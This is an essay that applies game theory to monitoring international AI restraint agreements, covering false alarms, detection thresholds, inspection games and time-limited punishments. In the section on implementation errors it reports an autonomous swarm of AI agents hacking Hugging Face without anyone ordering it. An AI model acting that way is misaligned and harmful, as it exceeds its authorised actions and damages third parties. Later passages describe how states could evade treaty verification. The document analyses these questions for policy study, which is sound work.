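# False alarms and forgiveness in AI restraint agreements

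## Restraint agreements and the two errors of monitoring

An AI restraint agreement is an agreement between states to pause, cap or slow some kind of AI development or deployment. It might cap the computing power used to train a single model, limit how many specialised chips anyone may gather outside inspected buildings, or forbid particular lines of research. No court or police force has authority over the states that sign, so each has to monitor the others and threaten to respond to cheating. Monitoring is imperfect, so a state will sometimes see cheating where there is none and sometimes miss real cheating. How often each error happens, and how the state then acts, largely determine whether the threat preserves the agreement or accidentally destroys it.

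No such agreement is in force as of December 2026, though drafts exist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (a count of the arithmetic in a run) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Governments have agreed to much less. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue and open a channel for AI incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). When Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's official account included a single line on the subject (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent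 added that the two leaders wanted humans to take part in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). None of this caps, pauses or slows development. Because there is no record of how a real AI restraint agreement holds or fails, the reasoning has to start from a model.

### Why a threat can make compliance pay

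The usual model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game that two sides play many times, in which each side gains by cheating in any one round but both do better if both comply. Let a round last one quarter of a year. In each quarter each state either keeps to the limit or secretly goes beyond it, and the payoffs are these, with A's first:

| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
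| A cheats | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists label the four numbers T = 5 (cheating alone), R = 3 (mutual compliance), P = 1 (mutual defection, here an unrestrained race) and S = 0 (complying alone). The units are arbitrary. The dilemma arises because T > R > P > S and because R exceeds the average of T and S, which is 2.5. Without the second condition, the two states could do better by taking turns cheating than by both complying.

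If the agreement lasts only one quarter, neither side can retaliate later, so each does better by cheating. If B complies, A gets 5 by cheating instead of 3; if B cheats, A gets 1 by cheating instead of 0. The same is true for B, so both cheat and each gets 1. Repetition changes the calculation because a side can base its conduct next quarter on what it sees this quarter. How much that matters depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that represents the weight a side gives to the next quarter relative to the present one.

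Take the harshest rule first. Under "grim trigger" each state complies until it sees a violation, and after that it never complies again. Suppose for the moment that monitoring is perfect. A state that complies for good can expect

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

A state that cheats now collects 5 once and then 1 in every later quarter:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ).

Complying is worth at least as much as cheating whenever δ is 1/2 or more. At δ = 0.9, complying is worth 30 and cheating 14. Compared with complying, the cheater gains 2 this quarter but loses 2 in every later quarter, and those losses have a present value of 18.

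A government with a δ of 0.9 per quarter is not especially patient, since it values a benefit one year away at about 66% of the same benefit now. But a government that expects to lose office within months, or expects its rival to leave the agreement soon anyway, may put much less weight on later quarters. If its δ falls below 1/2, the threat of a return to the race is not enough to deter it, and the model allows its rival no harsher punishment.

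Real states have more to choose from. Retaliation against a suspected breach of an AI agreement could take at least four forms:

- Resuming development. This is the model's own punishment, and it takes both sides from 3 down to 1.
- Sanctions, including the visa bans that Scher and colleagues put among the standard means of pressure.
- Withdrawing access to chips or computing power. The United States already does this as a matter of rivalry, with no agreement to enforce. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting its Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent capacity, as AsiaOne reported.
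- Sabotage, or in the milder wording of the same draft agreement, disrupting the development of superintelligence if needed.

Sanctions, lost access and sabotage can all push a cheater's payoff below 1, so they can deter a state that the mere prospect of a race would not. They also do more harm when the accused state is innocent.

### What monitoring gets wrong

So far we have assumed that each state sees exactly what the other does. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky 2024), a survey of how imperfect information drives conflict, notes a basic lesson of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which is that cooperation depends on how precise monitoring is as well as on the discount factor. Monitoring can report a violation that didn't happen or miss one that did.

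A false alarm is a signal that a state reads as a violation when there was none. For example, a company might start serving a newly popular model to millions of customers, and analysts abroad might mistake the jump in its data centre's power use for a forbidden training run. The probability of a false alarm in a period when everyone complies is *a*.

A missed violation is a breach that raises no alarm. If *d* is the probability per period that cheating raises an alarm, the probability of a miss is 1 − *d*. For example, a laboratory might spread a forbidden run over dozens of small sites, each too ordinary to attract attention, and observers might fail to connect them.

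An alarm can also correctly detect a breach that the state did not intend, which is called an implementation error. For example, a company might start a training run without authorisation. A newer possibility is that the AI software itself acts in ways nobody ordered. In July 2026 an autonomous swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). No treaty covered the hack. If one had, and the victim had been a Chinese platform, Beijing would have faced a real breach that the United States had not decided to commit.

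Misperception, by contrast, occurs when an observer wrongly concludes that a compliant rival has cheated. An intelligence service might conclude that a large order of chips is for a secret training cluster when a weather service has bought them for forecasting. Acemoglu and Wolitzky use the word more broadly, to include cases where a low-level commander acts more aggressively than his leaders wished and the rival blames the leaders. For a restraint agreement, it helps to distinguish misperceptions from implementation errors because they leave the accused government with different ways to respond. It can find and admit a breach caused by an implementation error, but after a misperception it has no breach to find, and its honest denial sounds the same as a cheater's.

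The parties may not agree on which of these has happened. On 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models, and said the Chinese government was likely aware of it. Lim and Kok write that China called the charge groundless. If an agreement had forbidden such copying, the American account would make it a violation that the state at least tolerated. If the firms had acted without the government's knowledge, it would be an implementation error. If the Chinese denial were true, the accusation would be a misperception. The evidence each government was willing to show might not be enough to settle which it was.

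### Who knows about the error

Whether an error does lasting damage depends partly on who sees the mistaken signal. A public signal is one that all parties see alike, such as an inspectors' report on a monitored data centre that goes to every signatory at once. A private signal is one that only one party sees, such as a report from an informant inside a laboratory, which the receiving state keeps secret to protect the source.

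Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that such errors can matter a great deal. In their model, which is related to the prisoner's dilemma, two states interact repeatedly and take turns moving first. A "normal" state prefers peace as long as it expects peace in return, a "bad" state always acts aggressively, and neither state knows which kind the other is. There is a small probability that the state moving second misreads a peaceful first move as an aggressive one.

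If both sides see the signal, a normal state knows when its rival has misread a peaceful move. It does not treat the hostile reply as proof that the rival is bad, and it keeps making peaceful moves until the rival reads one correctly. Two normal states therefore reach lasting peace with probability 1, however unlucky their start.

Suppose instead that only the observer sees the signal. State A makes a peaceful move, but B misreads it as hostile. B thinks worse of A and acts aggressively on its next turn. A doesn't know about the misreading, so it takes B's aggression as evidence that B is hostile and responds aggressively, which seems to confirm B's suspicion. If misreadings are rare enough, a single one in the first round can leave two normal states in conflict permanently, because a state that seldom misreads signals has more reason to believe a hostile one.

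The result does not transfer directly to a restraint agreement. The states in this model care only about the current round, so the threat of future punishment does not influence them, and a normal state does not benefit from cheating on a peaceful partner. But the mechanism does carry over. The same false alarm can cause a brief disruption or start a permanent conflict, depending on whether the accused state learns that it occurred. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also point out that research on cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma has concentrated on public signals, which are the more favourable case. States that watch each other's AI programmes through their intelligence services would often have private signals instead.

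### One alarm and out

Even with public signals, grim trigger works badly when false alarms are possible. Suppose both states comply every quarter, any alarm permanently ends cooperation, and the probability of a false alarm is *a* = 0.02 per quarter, independent of earlier quarters. The 2% is illustrative; no agreement is in force, so nobody has measured the real rate.

The agreement gets through any one quarter with probability 0.98 and through *n* quarters with probability 0.98^n. Its expected life, L, follows from a short argument. The agreement lasts at least until the first quarter's verdict, and with probability 0.98 it then faces the same prospects afresh, so

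L = 1 + 0.98 L, which gives L = 1 / 0.02 = 50 quarters,

or twelve and a half years. That average flatters the rule, because a few lucky agreements last a very long time and pull it up. The point by which collapse is as likely as not comes where 0.98^n = 0.5, at *n* = ln 0.5 / ln 0.98, or about 34 quarters. That is eight and a half years, and nobody has cheated.

| False alarms per quarter | Mean life | Even chance of collapse within | Chance of lasting ten years |
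|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 200 quarters | about 138 quarters | 82% |
| 1% | 100 quarters | about 69 quarters | 67% |
| 2% | 50 quarters | about 34 quarters | 45% |
| 5% | 20 quarters | about 14 quarters | 13% |

These rates are for the agreement as a whole. If two states monitor separately, each with an independent 2% chance of a false alarm per quarter, and either one's alarm ends the agreement, the combined rate is 1 − 0.98², or 3.96%. The agreement's mean life then drops to about 25 quarters. Each additional state with its own monitors and trigger shortens it further. Once the agreement ends, each side's payoff falls from 3 a quarter to 1 and stays there, because the rule has no way to restore cooperation.

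The case for better monitoring looks strong under the mechanical rule, where halving the rate of false alarms doubles an agreement's mean life. That proportion doesn't hold in another version of Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, in which each side remembers only the last signal it saw, and the two fall into conflict after a misreading and try peace again at fixed intervals. As misreadings become rarer, each one damages trust more and the conflict that follows lasts longer, so the share of time spent in conflict doesn't approach zero even as the error rate does.

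The table alone doesn't show why a state should react to apparent violations at all. If it never reacted, no false alarm could end the agreement, but nothing would hold its rival to it either. Against a state that always complies, a cheater collects 5 every quarter instead of 3. At δ = 0.9 this is worth 50 instead of 30, and the more the cheater values future payoffs, the more it gains by cheating. The trusting state gets 0 every quarter, while an open race from the start would have been worth 10 to it, so it would have been better off with no agreement.

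Missed violations cause a milder form of the same problem, because a state cannot respond to a violation it has not seen. If monitors have a one-in-four chance of catching a cheater in any quarter, the cheating lasts four quarters on average before the first alarm, and the cheater receives a payoff of 5 in each. The best known of the less drastic alternatives to grim trigger is tit-for-tat, in which a state complies first and then copies the other side's last observed move. Because tit-for-tat also relies on what a state observes, it is vulnerable to both false alarms and missed violations.

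## Deciding when a signal counts as a violation

Grim trigger and tit-for-tat specify how a state acts once it has observed a violation, but not what counts as observing one. Monitors will often have only indirect evidence, such as a data centre that draws somewhat more power than its declared work needs or a chip order from an unknown buyer, and will rarely find a written order for a forbidden training run. Someone therefore has to decide how much indirect evidence is enough to count as a violation.

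### The threshold and its trade-off

Suppose analysts combine everything they learn about a rival each quarter into one score. When the rival complies, the score varies around 0, usually by no more than a point or two, because data centres that follow the agreement sometimes have unusual power bills too. When the rival cheats, the score varies just as much around 2.5. (Both distributions are normal, with a standard deviation of 1.) The distributions overlap, so a score of 1.5 could come from a rival that is complying or one that is cheating.

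The alarm threshold is the strength of evidence at which a state treats a violation as having occurred, which here is a cut-off on the score. The false-alarm probability *a* is the share of the compliant distribution above the cut-off, and the detection probability *d* is the share of the cheating distribution above it.

| Threshold | False alarms (*a*) | Detection (*d*) | *d*/*a* |
|---|---|---|---|
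| 1.0 | 16% | 93% | 6 |
| 1.64 | 5% | 80% | 16 |
| 2.33 | 1% | 57% | 57 |
| 3.0 | 0.13% | 31% | about 230 |

If a state raises the threshold for treating a signal as a violation, it will have fewer false alarms but miss more real violations. Lowering the threshold has the opposite effect. To reduce both kinds of error, the state needs better evidence, which makes it easier to distinguish violations from compliance.

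Plotting *d* against *a* for every possible threshold gives a curve. It starts at (0, 0), where the state never raises an alarm, and ends at (1, 1), where it always does. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, calls this the identification curve; engineers call it the receiver operating characteristic. A worthless test's curve runs along the diagonal, while a perfect test's goes straight up the left edge and then along the top. One monitoring system is better than another if its curve lies above and to the left of the other's.

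A single figure for monitoring quality is therefore misleading. O'Neill recounts that in 1979 US Defense Secretary Harold Brown described a scheme in which monitoring was rated "high confidence" if it would detect a violation at least 90% of the time. Because that scale doesn't count false alarms, a state could get a perfect rating by accusing its rival every quarter, but no agreement would survive that.

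The likelihood ratio of an alarm, *d*/*a*, is how many times more probable the alarm is if the rival cheats than if it complies. At the 5% threshold it is 16 for all alarms taken together, from marginal to overwhelming. For a score exactly on the threshold, the likelihood ratio is the slope of the curve at that point, only about 2.7 in this example. If an intelligence service reports "an alarm" to its ministers without the score, they cannot tell whether it is marginal or overwhelming.

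### What an alarm is worth

Even a likelihood ratio of 16 does not make an alarm convincing by itself. Suppose that before looking at any evidence a state puts the chance of cheating in a given quarter at 2%, and that *d* = 0.8 and *a* = 0.05. Over 1,000 such quarters the rival cheats in 20 and the monitors raise an alarm in 16 of those. It complies in the other 980, and the monitors raise a false alarm in 49. That makes 65 alarms, of which 16 are real:

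16 / (16 + 49) ≈ 25%.

Three in four alarms are false, even though the monitors are right 95% of the time about a compliant rival. Compliance is so much more common than cheating that a 5% error rate in compliant quarters produces more alarms than cheating does. The calculation is easier with odds. The odds of cheating after an alarm are the odds before it multiplied by *d*/*a*, which is 16 here. A 2% chance of cheating is odds of 1 to 49, so the odds after an alarm are 16 to 49.

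The answer depends heavily on the initial 2% estimate. An analyst who starts from a 20% chance of cheating would conclude from the same alarm that there is an 80% chance the rival cheated. O'Neill stresses that both analysts can be rational. Two groups in one government can agree on the strength of the evidence and still disagree about guilt because they started with different views of the rival.

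Besides estimating the probability of guilt, a state has to weigh the harm of accusing an innocent rival against the harm of letting a violation pass. If the two are equal, it should accuse when guilt is more likely than not. If a missed violation is three times as harmful, it should accuse when the probability of guilt is above 25%. The probability in this example is very close to that threshold, so the state would have almost no reason to prefer either choice.

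One remedy is to require confirmation. Suppose the state acts only if two monitoring systems, each with *d* = 0.8 and *a* = 0.05, both raise an alarm, and their errors are independent. The odds of cheating become 1 × 16 × 16 to 49, or 256 to 49, so a double alarm means cheating about 84% of the time. However, the chance that both systems detect a real violation is only 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%.

Having many sites to watch has the opposite effect. If an agreement covers twenty sites and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm in a quarter, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. Over a year it is 55%. To reduce the combined quarterly rate to 5%, the state would have to cut the rate at each site to about 0.26%. On the score scale used above, that requires a threshold of 2.8, at which cheating at any one site raises an alarm only 38% of the time. A cheater needs only one site, so a bigger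 inspection programme can make a single well-hidden violation less likely to be caught unless the evidence from each site also improves.

### Counting alarms

A state can also wait for alarms to accumulate. Take a cheap monitor that reports once a month, with *a* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.5. One alarm from it has a likelihood ratio of only 5. Now let the state act only if at least three alarms arrive within six months. A compliant rival reaches three with probability

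1 − 0.9^6 − 6(0.1)(0.9^5) − 15(0.1²)(0.9^4) = 1 − 0.531 − 0.354 − 0.098 ≈ 1.6%.

If a rival cheats throughout the six months, all 64 patterns of alarm and silence are equally likely. Of these, 42 contain at least three alarms, so the state acts 66% of the time. The likelihood ratio has risen from 5 to about 41.

| Alarms needed in six months | Compliant rival reaches it | Cheating rival reaches it | Ratio |
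|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 98% | 2 |
| 2 | 11% | 89% | 8 |
| 3 | 1.6% | 66% | 41 |
| 4 | 0.13% | 34% | about 270 |

A state that acted on every alarm would wrongly accuse a compliant rival about once in ten months. If it needs three and starts a new count every half-year, it does so about once in 32 years. (A count that rolls forward month by month gives chance more opportunities to produce three alarms close together, so mistakes come somewhat more often than that.)

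Waiting for a third alarm delays the response. Against a steady cheater, the first alarm arrives after two months on average and the third after six. *Inspector Leadership Games* (1992) notes that the two overall error probabilities are a sufficient measure only if the players do not care about timing, and in a restraint agreement they do. *Timely inspection and deterrence* accounts for timing with a "critical time", within which inspectors must detect illegal activity for the agreement to serve its purpose. If the critical time is four months, a state that acts on the first alarm would meet it 94% of the time, while a state that waits for three alarms would meet it only 31% of the time. The delay is most dangerous when the cheater is close to an irreversible lead.

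### When errors share a cause

This multiplication assumes that the errors are independent, and there are good reasons to doubt that they are. Two systems that look different may react to the same thing. For example, a satellite that measures waste heat and an analyst who tracks electricity sales could both mistake the same burst of customer traffic for a training run.

Suppose that whenever the first system gives a false alarm, the second has a 50% chance of giving one too. The second alarm is then only 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as likely under cheating as under compliance, instead of 16 times. After both alarms, the odds of cheating are 25.6 to 49, a probability of 34%, compared with 84% if the systems' errors were independent. A government that wrongly assumed independence would think its rival was very likely cheating when the rival was probably innocent.

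Counting rules fail in the same way over time. Suppose one compliant site in ten has a permanent innocent feature, such as an unusual cooling system, that sets off the monitor every month, and the other nine never set it off. The monthly false-alarm rate is still 10%, but 10% of compliant sites reach three alarms in six months instead of 1.6%, and all of those reach six. The later alarms have the same cause as the first, so they add no evidence of a violation.

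If one flaw in the shared software causes every false alarm at the twenty sites, the chance of at least one false alarm falls from 18% back to 1%. But when the flaw does trigger an alarm, all twenty sites go off together, which looks like a national programme of cheating. Before a state relies on several alarms, it has to ask whether one innocent event could have caused them all. It can't tell from the number of alarms, so it has to understand how the monitors work.

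### The rival adjusts to the threshold

So far the 2% chance of cheating has been fixed, but a government may cheat more if it learns that its rival now requires stronger evidence before calling something a violation. Inspection games deal with this problem. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes the subject as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing and traces it to the arms control problems of the 1960s.

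*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes an inspection game with false alarms. The inspected state gains *G* from an undetected violation, loses *L* if the inspector catches it violating, and loses *F* if the inspector accuses it when it has complied. Setting all three at 2 matches the payoffs used so far, in which cheating alone yields 5 instead of 3 and a quarter of punishment yields 1 instead of 3. If the inspector always checked and never raised a false alarm, the state would comply whenever *d* exceeded *G*/(*G* + *L*), which is 1/2.

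False alarms upset this result if the inspector can choose each time whether to check. Were the state certain to comply, checking could produce nothing but false alarms, and the inspector would be better off staying at home. But if the inspector stays at home, the state cheats. The only equilibrium is one in which both act unpredictably, and the state cheats with a probability *q* given by

1/*q* = 1 + *k* × *d*/*a*,

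where *k* is the inspector's benefit from catching a violation instead of missing it, divided by its cost from a false alarm. With *k* = 1, a likelihood ratio of 5 gives cheating 17% of the time, a ratio of 16 gives 6%, and a ratio of 41 gives 2.4%.

When this *q* replaces the 2% in the earlier calculation, the odds of cheating before an alarm are 1 to *k* × *d*/*a*. An alarm multiplies those odds by *d*/*a*, so the ratio cancels and leaves odds of 1 to *k*. With *k* = 1, the rival is cheating in half the cases where an alarm sounds, however good the monitors are. Better monitors don't make an alarm more convincing, because the rival has already responded to them by cheating less.

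O'Neill found a stronger effect in a model where the observer is unsure how much its rival wants to cheat. He compares a poor indicator, which signals guilt in 30% of violations and 20% of compliant cases, with a much better one, which does so in 76% and 10%. With the better indicator, the probability of cheating falls from 53% to 12%. Yet a guilty signal is correct 63% of the time with the poor indicator and only 50% of the time with the better one, because the rival is less likely to have cheated in the first place. O'Neill was answering Reagan administration officials who wanted verification that left as little ambiguity as possible. He replied that verification exists to deter violations and avoid false alarms, and that a system can do both better while leaving its owner less sure what an alarm means.

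Better technology can have other perverse effects. Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, concludes that the better a verification technology is, the less often states will use it. The game just described shows why. With *a* = 0.05, the inspector has to check about 65% of the time to keep the other side indifferent between cheating and complying if *d* is 0.8, but only 57% of the time if *d* is 0.9. In another of O'Neill's examples, a better indicator slightly raises cheating, from 12.5% to 14.3%. Its main advantage is that it gives few false alarms, so the observer uses it cautiously, and the rival anticipates this. Both sides still prefer it to the old indicator.

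### Announcing the threshold

The inspector can do better by giving up its freedom to choose. In a second version of the game, Avenhaus has it check every time and announce in advance, credibly, the false-alarm probability it will accept. The inspected state then complies if its expected loss from false alarms is smaller than its expected net loss from cheating:

*F* × *a* < *L* × *d* − *G* × (1 − *d*).

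With all three values at 2 and the same score distributions as before, this holds for any threshold from 1 up to about 2.49. At that upper limit, *a* is 0.6% and *d* is just over 50%. If a state announces a slightly higher threshold to reduce false accusations against its rival, cheating becomes worthwhile.

Avenhaus shows that the inspector does best with the lowest false alarm rate that still deters violations. At that rate, slightly overestimating what the rival would gain from a violation leads to a few extra false alarms, but slightly underestimating it means the rival is not deterred at all. Unless a government knows its rival very well, it therefore has reason to choose a somewhat lower threshold than the calculated one.

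Officials have often objected that such models assume a state may cheat on a treaty it has just ratified. Avenhaus answers that showing that compliance is a state's best course requires working out what the state would get by cheating. O'Neill's objection is harder to meet. If the announcement works and the rival always complies, the inspector knows that every alarm is false, yet it must still carry out its threat against its own belief and interest. O'Neill thinks a sensible government would not do this unless something forced it to, so his own model leaves out such commitments. A treaty could supply some of that force, for example by making an inspection automatic after an alarm, which is much easier to believe in than automatic retaliation.

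More checking is not always worth the false alarms it causes, either. Avenhaus also considers a nuclear or chemical facility that inspectors examine thoroughly at the end of each year, when they are certain to find any violation, and less thoroughly in between. This resembles the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which verifies the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The interim visits shorten the time to detection, but each can produce a false alarm, which harms both sides. If the penalty at the end of the year already exceeds what the state could gain by cheating all year, the interim visits add false alarms but no deterrence. The model assumes that inspectors can always clear up a false alarm with a fixed loss, after which the game continues. That assumption may be too optimistic for AI, because evidence of what a cluster was computing last month may no longer exist.

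### Cheating within the tolerance

In these games a state either violates the agreement or does not, but real violations vary in size, and a government that knows the tolerance knows how large a violation it can commit safely. For example, the draft by Scher and colleagues sets a limit of 10^24 operations. If monitors could measure a run only to within 30%, and the parties agreed to overlook any reading up to 1.3 × 10^24 to avoid accusing the innocent, an ambitious laboratory would plan its runs at 1.25 × 10^24, because the effective limit would be 1.3 × 10^24.

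Counting rules have the same weakness. Suppose the rule of three alarms in six months is public, and so is each alarm as it occurs. A rival can cheat every month until the second alarm and then comply for the rest of the period. On average it cheats for 3.75 of the six months. Its probability of reaching a third alarm is about 20%, compared with 66% for a rival that cheats throughout. Any third alarm is also false, because the rival is complying by then.

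Keeping the tolerance secret would make this harder, but the announcement was what deterred cheating. Because predictable monitoring is easy to evade, a state could publish the general rule and randomly vary details such as which months it counts or which sites it examines closely. Avenhaus applies the same theory to ticket inspection on Munich's public transport, where habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before their tickets could be checked.

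Too low a threshold also damages deterrence, though more slowly. When three alarms in four turn out to be false, investigators come to expect that the next one will be false too. If the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 20% and nothing else changes, the chance that an alarm reflects cheating falls from 25% to 7.5%, and a state that acts only when that chance is at least 25% would now be right to ignore the alarm. A rival that understands this can raise the false-alarm rate on purpose by running permitted jobs that resemble forbidden ones, inviting inspection, and proving its innocence each time. It can then begin the real violation once the inspectors have stopped coming, and it would not have to hide the violation very well, because nobody would act on the monitors' reports.

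### When several states could be responsible

When an agreement has more than two parties, detecting a violation may not reveal who committed it. A hidden cluster in a third country might belong to any of several governments, and stolen model weights can rarely be traced to the thief. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) study this problem for cyberattacks in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*. In their model, one of several potential attackers, chosen at random, may get an opportunity to strike. The defender then sees an imperfect signal of whether an attack occurred and who was behind it, and decides whether to retaliate and against whom. It gains from retaliating against the guilty party and loses from retaliating against an innocent one. Besides false alarms and missed violations, monitoring can now produce a third error, misidentification, in which the defender detects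 an attack but blames the wrong attacker.

When a defender may misidentify its attacker, one potential attacker's aggression encourages the others. If one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after any attack and suspects the others less. The others then face less retaliation, so they attack more often too. Baliga and colleagues cite the attack on the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence carried it out through North Korean internet addresses, at a time when North Korea was already a likely suspect. In a restraint agreement, a signatory with a reputation for cheating would likewise draw suspicion away from others that cheat.

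Some improvements in the defender's information always strengthen deterrence in this model:

- Reducing false alarms. The defender then trusts its alarms more, and an attack makes a bigger difference to an attacker's chance of suffering retaliation.
- Detecting more attacks of a kind that only one attacker could have carried out.
- Detecting more attacks in general, if the newly detected ones are as easy to attribute as the others. What matters here is only the ratio of detections to false alarms, the *d*/*a* of the earlier sections, so raising *d* by some factor has the same effect as reducing *a* by that factor.
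- Failing to detect an attack at all, where the defender would otherwise have detected it without being confident enough to punish the attacker responsible. Such a detection deters nobody, and it makes the signal less useful as evidence against anyone else.

In 1998 the US Department of Defense traced intrusions into military computers to Abu Dhabi and at first blamed Iraq, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. The authors argue that if cases like this make Washington hesitate to answer real Iraqi attacks, it would have been better off not detecting the teenagers' intrusions.

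Two other improvements can backfire. One is detecting more attacks that are hard to attribute. Baliga and colleagues give an example in which Israel and Saudi Arabia may attack Iran, and Iran retaliates only if it is at least 75% sure who did it. At first Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks. It can receive two signals. One comes only from Saudi attacks and the other means a 76% chance that Israel attacked, so Iran acts on both. Then Iran learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the newly detected third look Saudi. Iran is no longer sure enough who is behind apparently Saudi attacks, so it stops retaliating for them. Saudi Arabia therefore attacks more, which makes Iran less sure who is behind apparently Israeli attacks, and it stops retaliating for those too. Israel took 80% of its opportunities to attack before the improvement and Saudi Arabia took 50%, but afterwards both take all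 of them.

Looking for conclusive evidence can encourage attacks when the existing evidence was already good enough to act on. In one example, a defender faces a single attacker. An alarm goes off in 75% of attacks and 25% of quiet periods, and the defender is willing to retaliate if the attacker is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. In equilibrium, the attacker strikes 25% of the time. The defender then discovers a snippet of code that only this attacker uses, and finds it in a quarter of all attacks. An alarm with the snippet is proof, but an alarm without it is now weaker evidence than before, because a real attack might have left the snippet. The defender retaliates for alarms without the snippet a third of the time, down from two-thirds for all alarms before the discovery, and the attack rate rises to 33%. Similarly, if chip logs sometimes gave conclusive evidence of a forbidden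 training run, a government that used to act on unusual power use might begin to wait for the logs.

Both results require the attackers to know what the defender can see. This assumption fits treaty inspections, whose methods the parties negotiate, better than espionage. If the defender improves its monitoring in secret, the improvement can only help it. The model also covers only a single encounter, in which the defender is never tempted to cheat and the accused never retaliates, so it cannot show whether a mistaken punishment would start a cycle of retaliation.

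Within those limits, Baliga and colleagues also ask what a defender should do if it can bind itself in advance, which O'Neill's sensible government cannot. It should commit to retaliating more than it would later want to, which leads all attackers to attack less. But it should not become harsher after every signal. In their example, a defender that cannot commit retaliates half the time after either a moderate or a strong signal. One that can commit retaliates three-quarters of the time after a strong signal and never after a moderate one. This deters attackers with little to gain, and once they have stopped, a moderate signal is much more likely to be a false alarm.

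## Punishment that sometimes falls on the innocent

Economists who studied cartels faced the same problem as O'Neill. If a threat deters all cheating, the only punishments left are for false alarms. They found that the answer changes when the parties deal with each other repeatedly. A cartel is a fair stand-in for a restraint agreement because its members promise to limit production, each could gain by secretly selling more, and no court will enforce the promise.

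### A punishment with an end date

In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, Green and Porter (1984) modelled a cartel whose members cannot see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which falls when a member overproduces but also when demand is weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods and then resume restraint.

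In a restraint agreement, the trigger could be a quarterly report from joint inspectors that both states see. If the report contains an alarm, both states develop without limits for the next *L* quarters and then return to the agreement. Nobody has to establish who cheated or extract a confession. Grim trigger is the special case in which *L* is infinite.

No firm in this model ever cheats. Each firm knows the others' costs and can work out that complying is their best course, so it learns only about demand from a low price. The firms still punish one another with price wars, even though they all know that no one has cheated.

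Carrying out the punishment is still in each state's own interest, which was not true for O'Neill's observer. Once a state expects its rival to race, it gets 1 from racing and 0 from complying. Both states also understand that if alarms had no consequences, complying would no longer be in their interest.

An AI agreement that lapsed for six months every few years might be working as its designers intended, though an outsider could easily mistake the lapses for failure. In Green and Porter's model, even a successful cartel has repeated price wars, so they reject the common view that such wars show a cartel failing to form.

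### How long the race has to last

The punishment must be long enough to deter cheating but no longer, because innocent states will serve it. The payoffs and the two error rates determine the shortest sufficient length.

Let *V* be the present value of the agreement to one state at the start of a quarter in which both comply. An endless race is worth P/(1 − δ), so the agreement is worth an extra

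W = V − P/(1 − δ).

During a punishment each state gets P every quarter, exactly as in an endless race, and it recovers the extra value W only after *L* quarters. A punishment therefore costs it

K = (1 − δ^L) W.

If both states comply, each gains R − P this quarter over what a race would give it. Next quarter it still has W, less the cost of a punishment if a false alarm has occurred:

W = (R − P) + δ(W − aK), which gives W = (R − P) / [1 − δ + δa(1 − δ^L)].

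Now suppose one state cheats for a single quarter. It gains T − R at once and raises the probability of an alarm from *a* to *d*. The expected cost is δ(d − a)K, so complying is at least as good whenever T − R ≤ δ(d − a)K. Substituting for K and dividing by R − P gives

(T − R)/(R − P) ≤ δ(d − a)(1 − δ^L) / [1 − δ + δa(1 − δ^L)].

Checking whether a state has a reason to cheat in a single quarter is enough, because the state faces the same choice the next time both are complying.

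With the payoffs used throughout, the left side is 1. This example uses δ = 0.95 and compares two monitors. The precise one detects cheating 80% of the time and gives a false alarm in 5% of quarters, while the poor one detects it 50% of the time and gives a false alarm in 20%.

With the precise monitor, a punishment of one quarter is too short. It makes the right side 0.68, so a cheater who gains 2 expects to lose only 1.36. Two quarters raise the right side to 1.27 and the expected loss to 2.54, which is enough to deter cheating. With the poor monitor, the condition reduces to 1 − δ^L ≥ 0.526, and the shortest punishment that satisfies it is fifteen quarters.

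| | Precise monitor | Poor monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, false alarms | 80%, 5% | 50%, 20% |
| Shortest punishment that deters | 2 quarters | 15 quarters |
| Average spell of compliance | 20 quarters | 5 quarters |
| Share of time spent punishing | 2/22, about 9% | 15/20, or 75% |
| Average payoff per quarter, discounted | 2.83 | 1.66 |

(A simple average over many years would be slightly lower, 2.82 and 1.5. Discounting favours the agreement because it starts with a spell of compliance.)

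The precise monitor makes a good agreement possible. Under grim trigger, the same monitor would have given each side only 2.03 a quarter, so ending the punishment after six months recovers most of what each side would lose to false alarms. With the poor monitor, the agreement does little to restrain either side, because two states that never cheat would race for nearly four years, comply for a little over one, and race again.

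### What patience cannot fix

More patient governments care more about losing future cooperation, which helps them sustain an agreement with the poor monitor up to a point. If the punishment is permanent, the condition above becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + d − 2a), which is 0.59 for the precise monitor and 0.91 for the poor one. A government with the δ of 0.9 assumed earlier could not sustain an agreement with the poor monitor at all.

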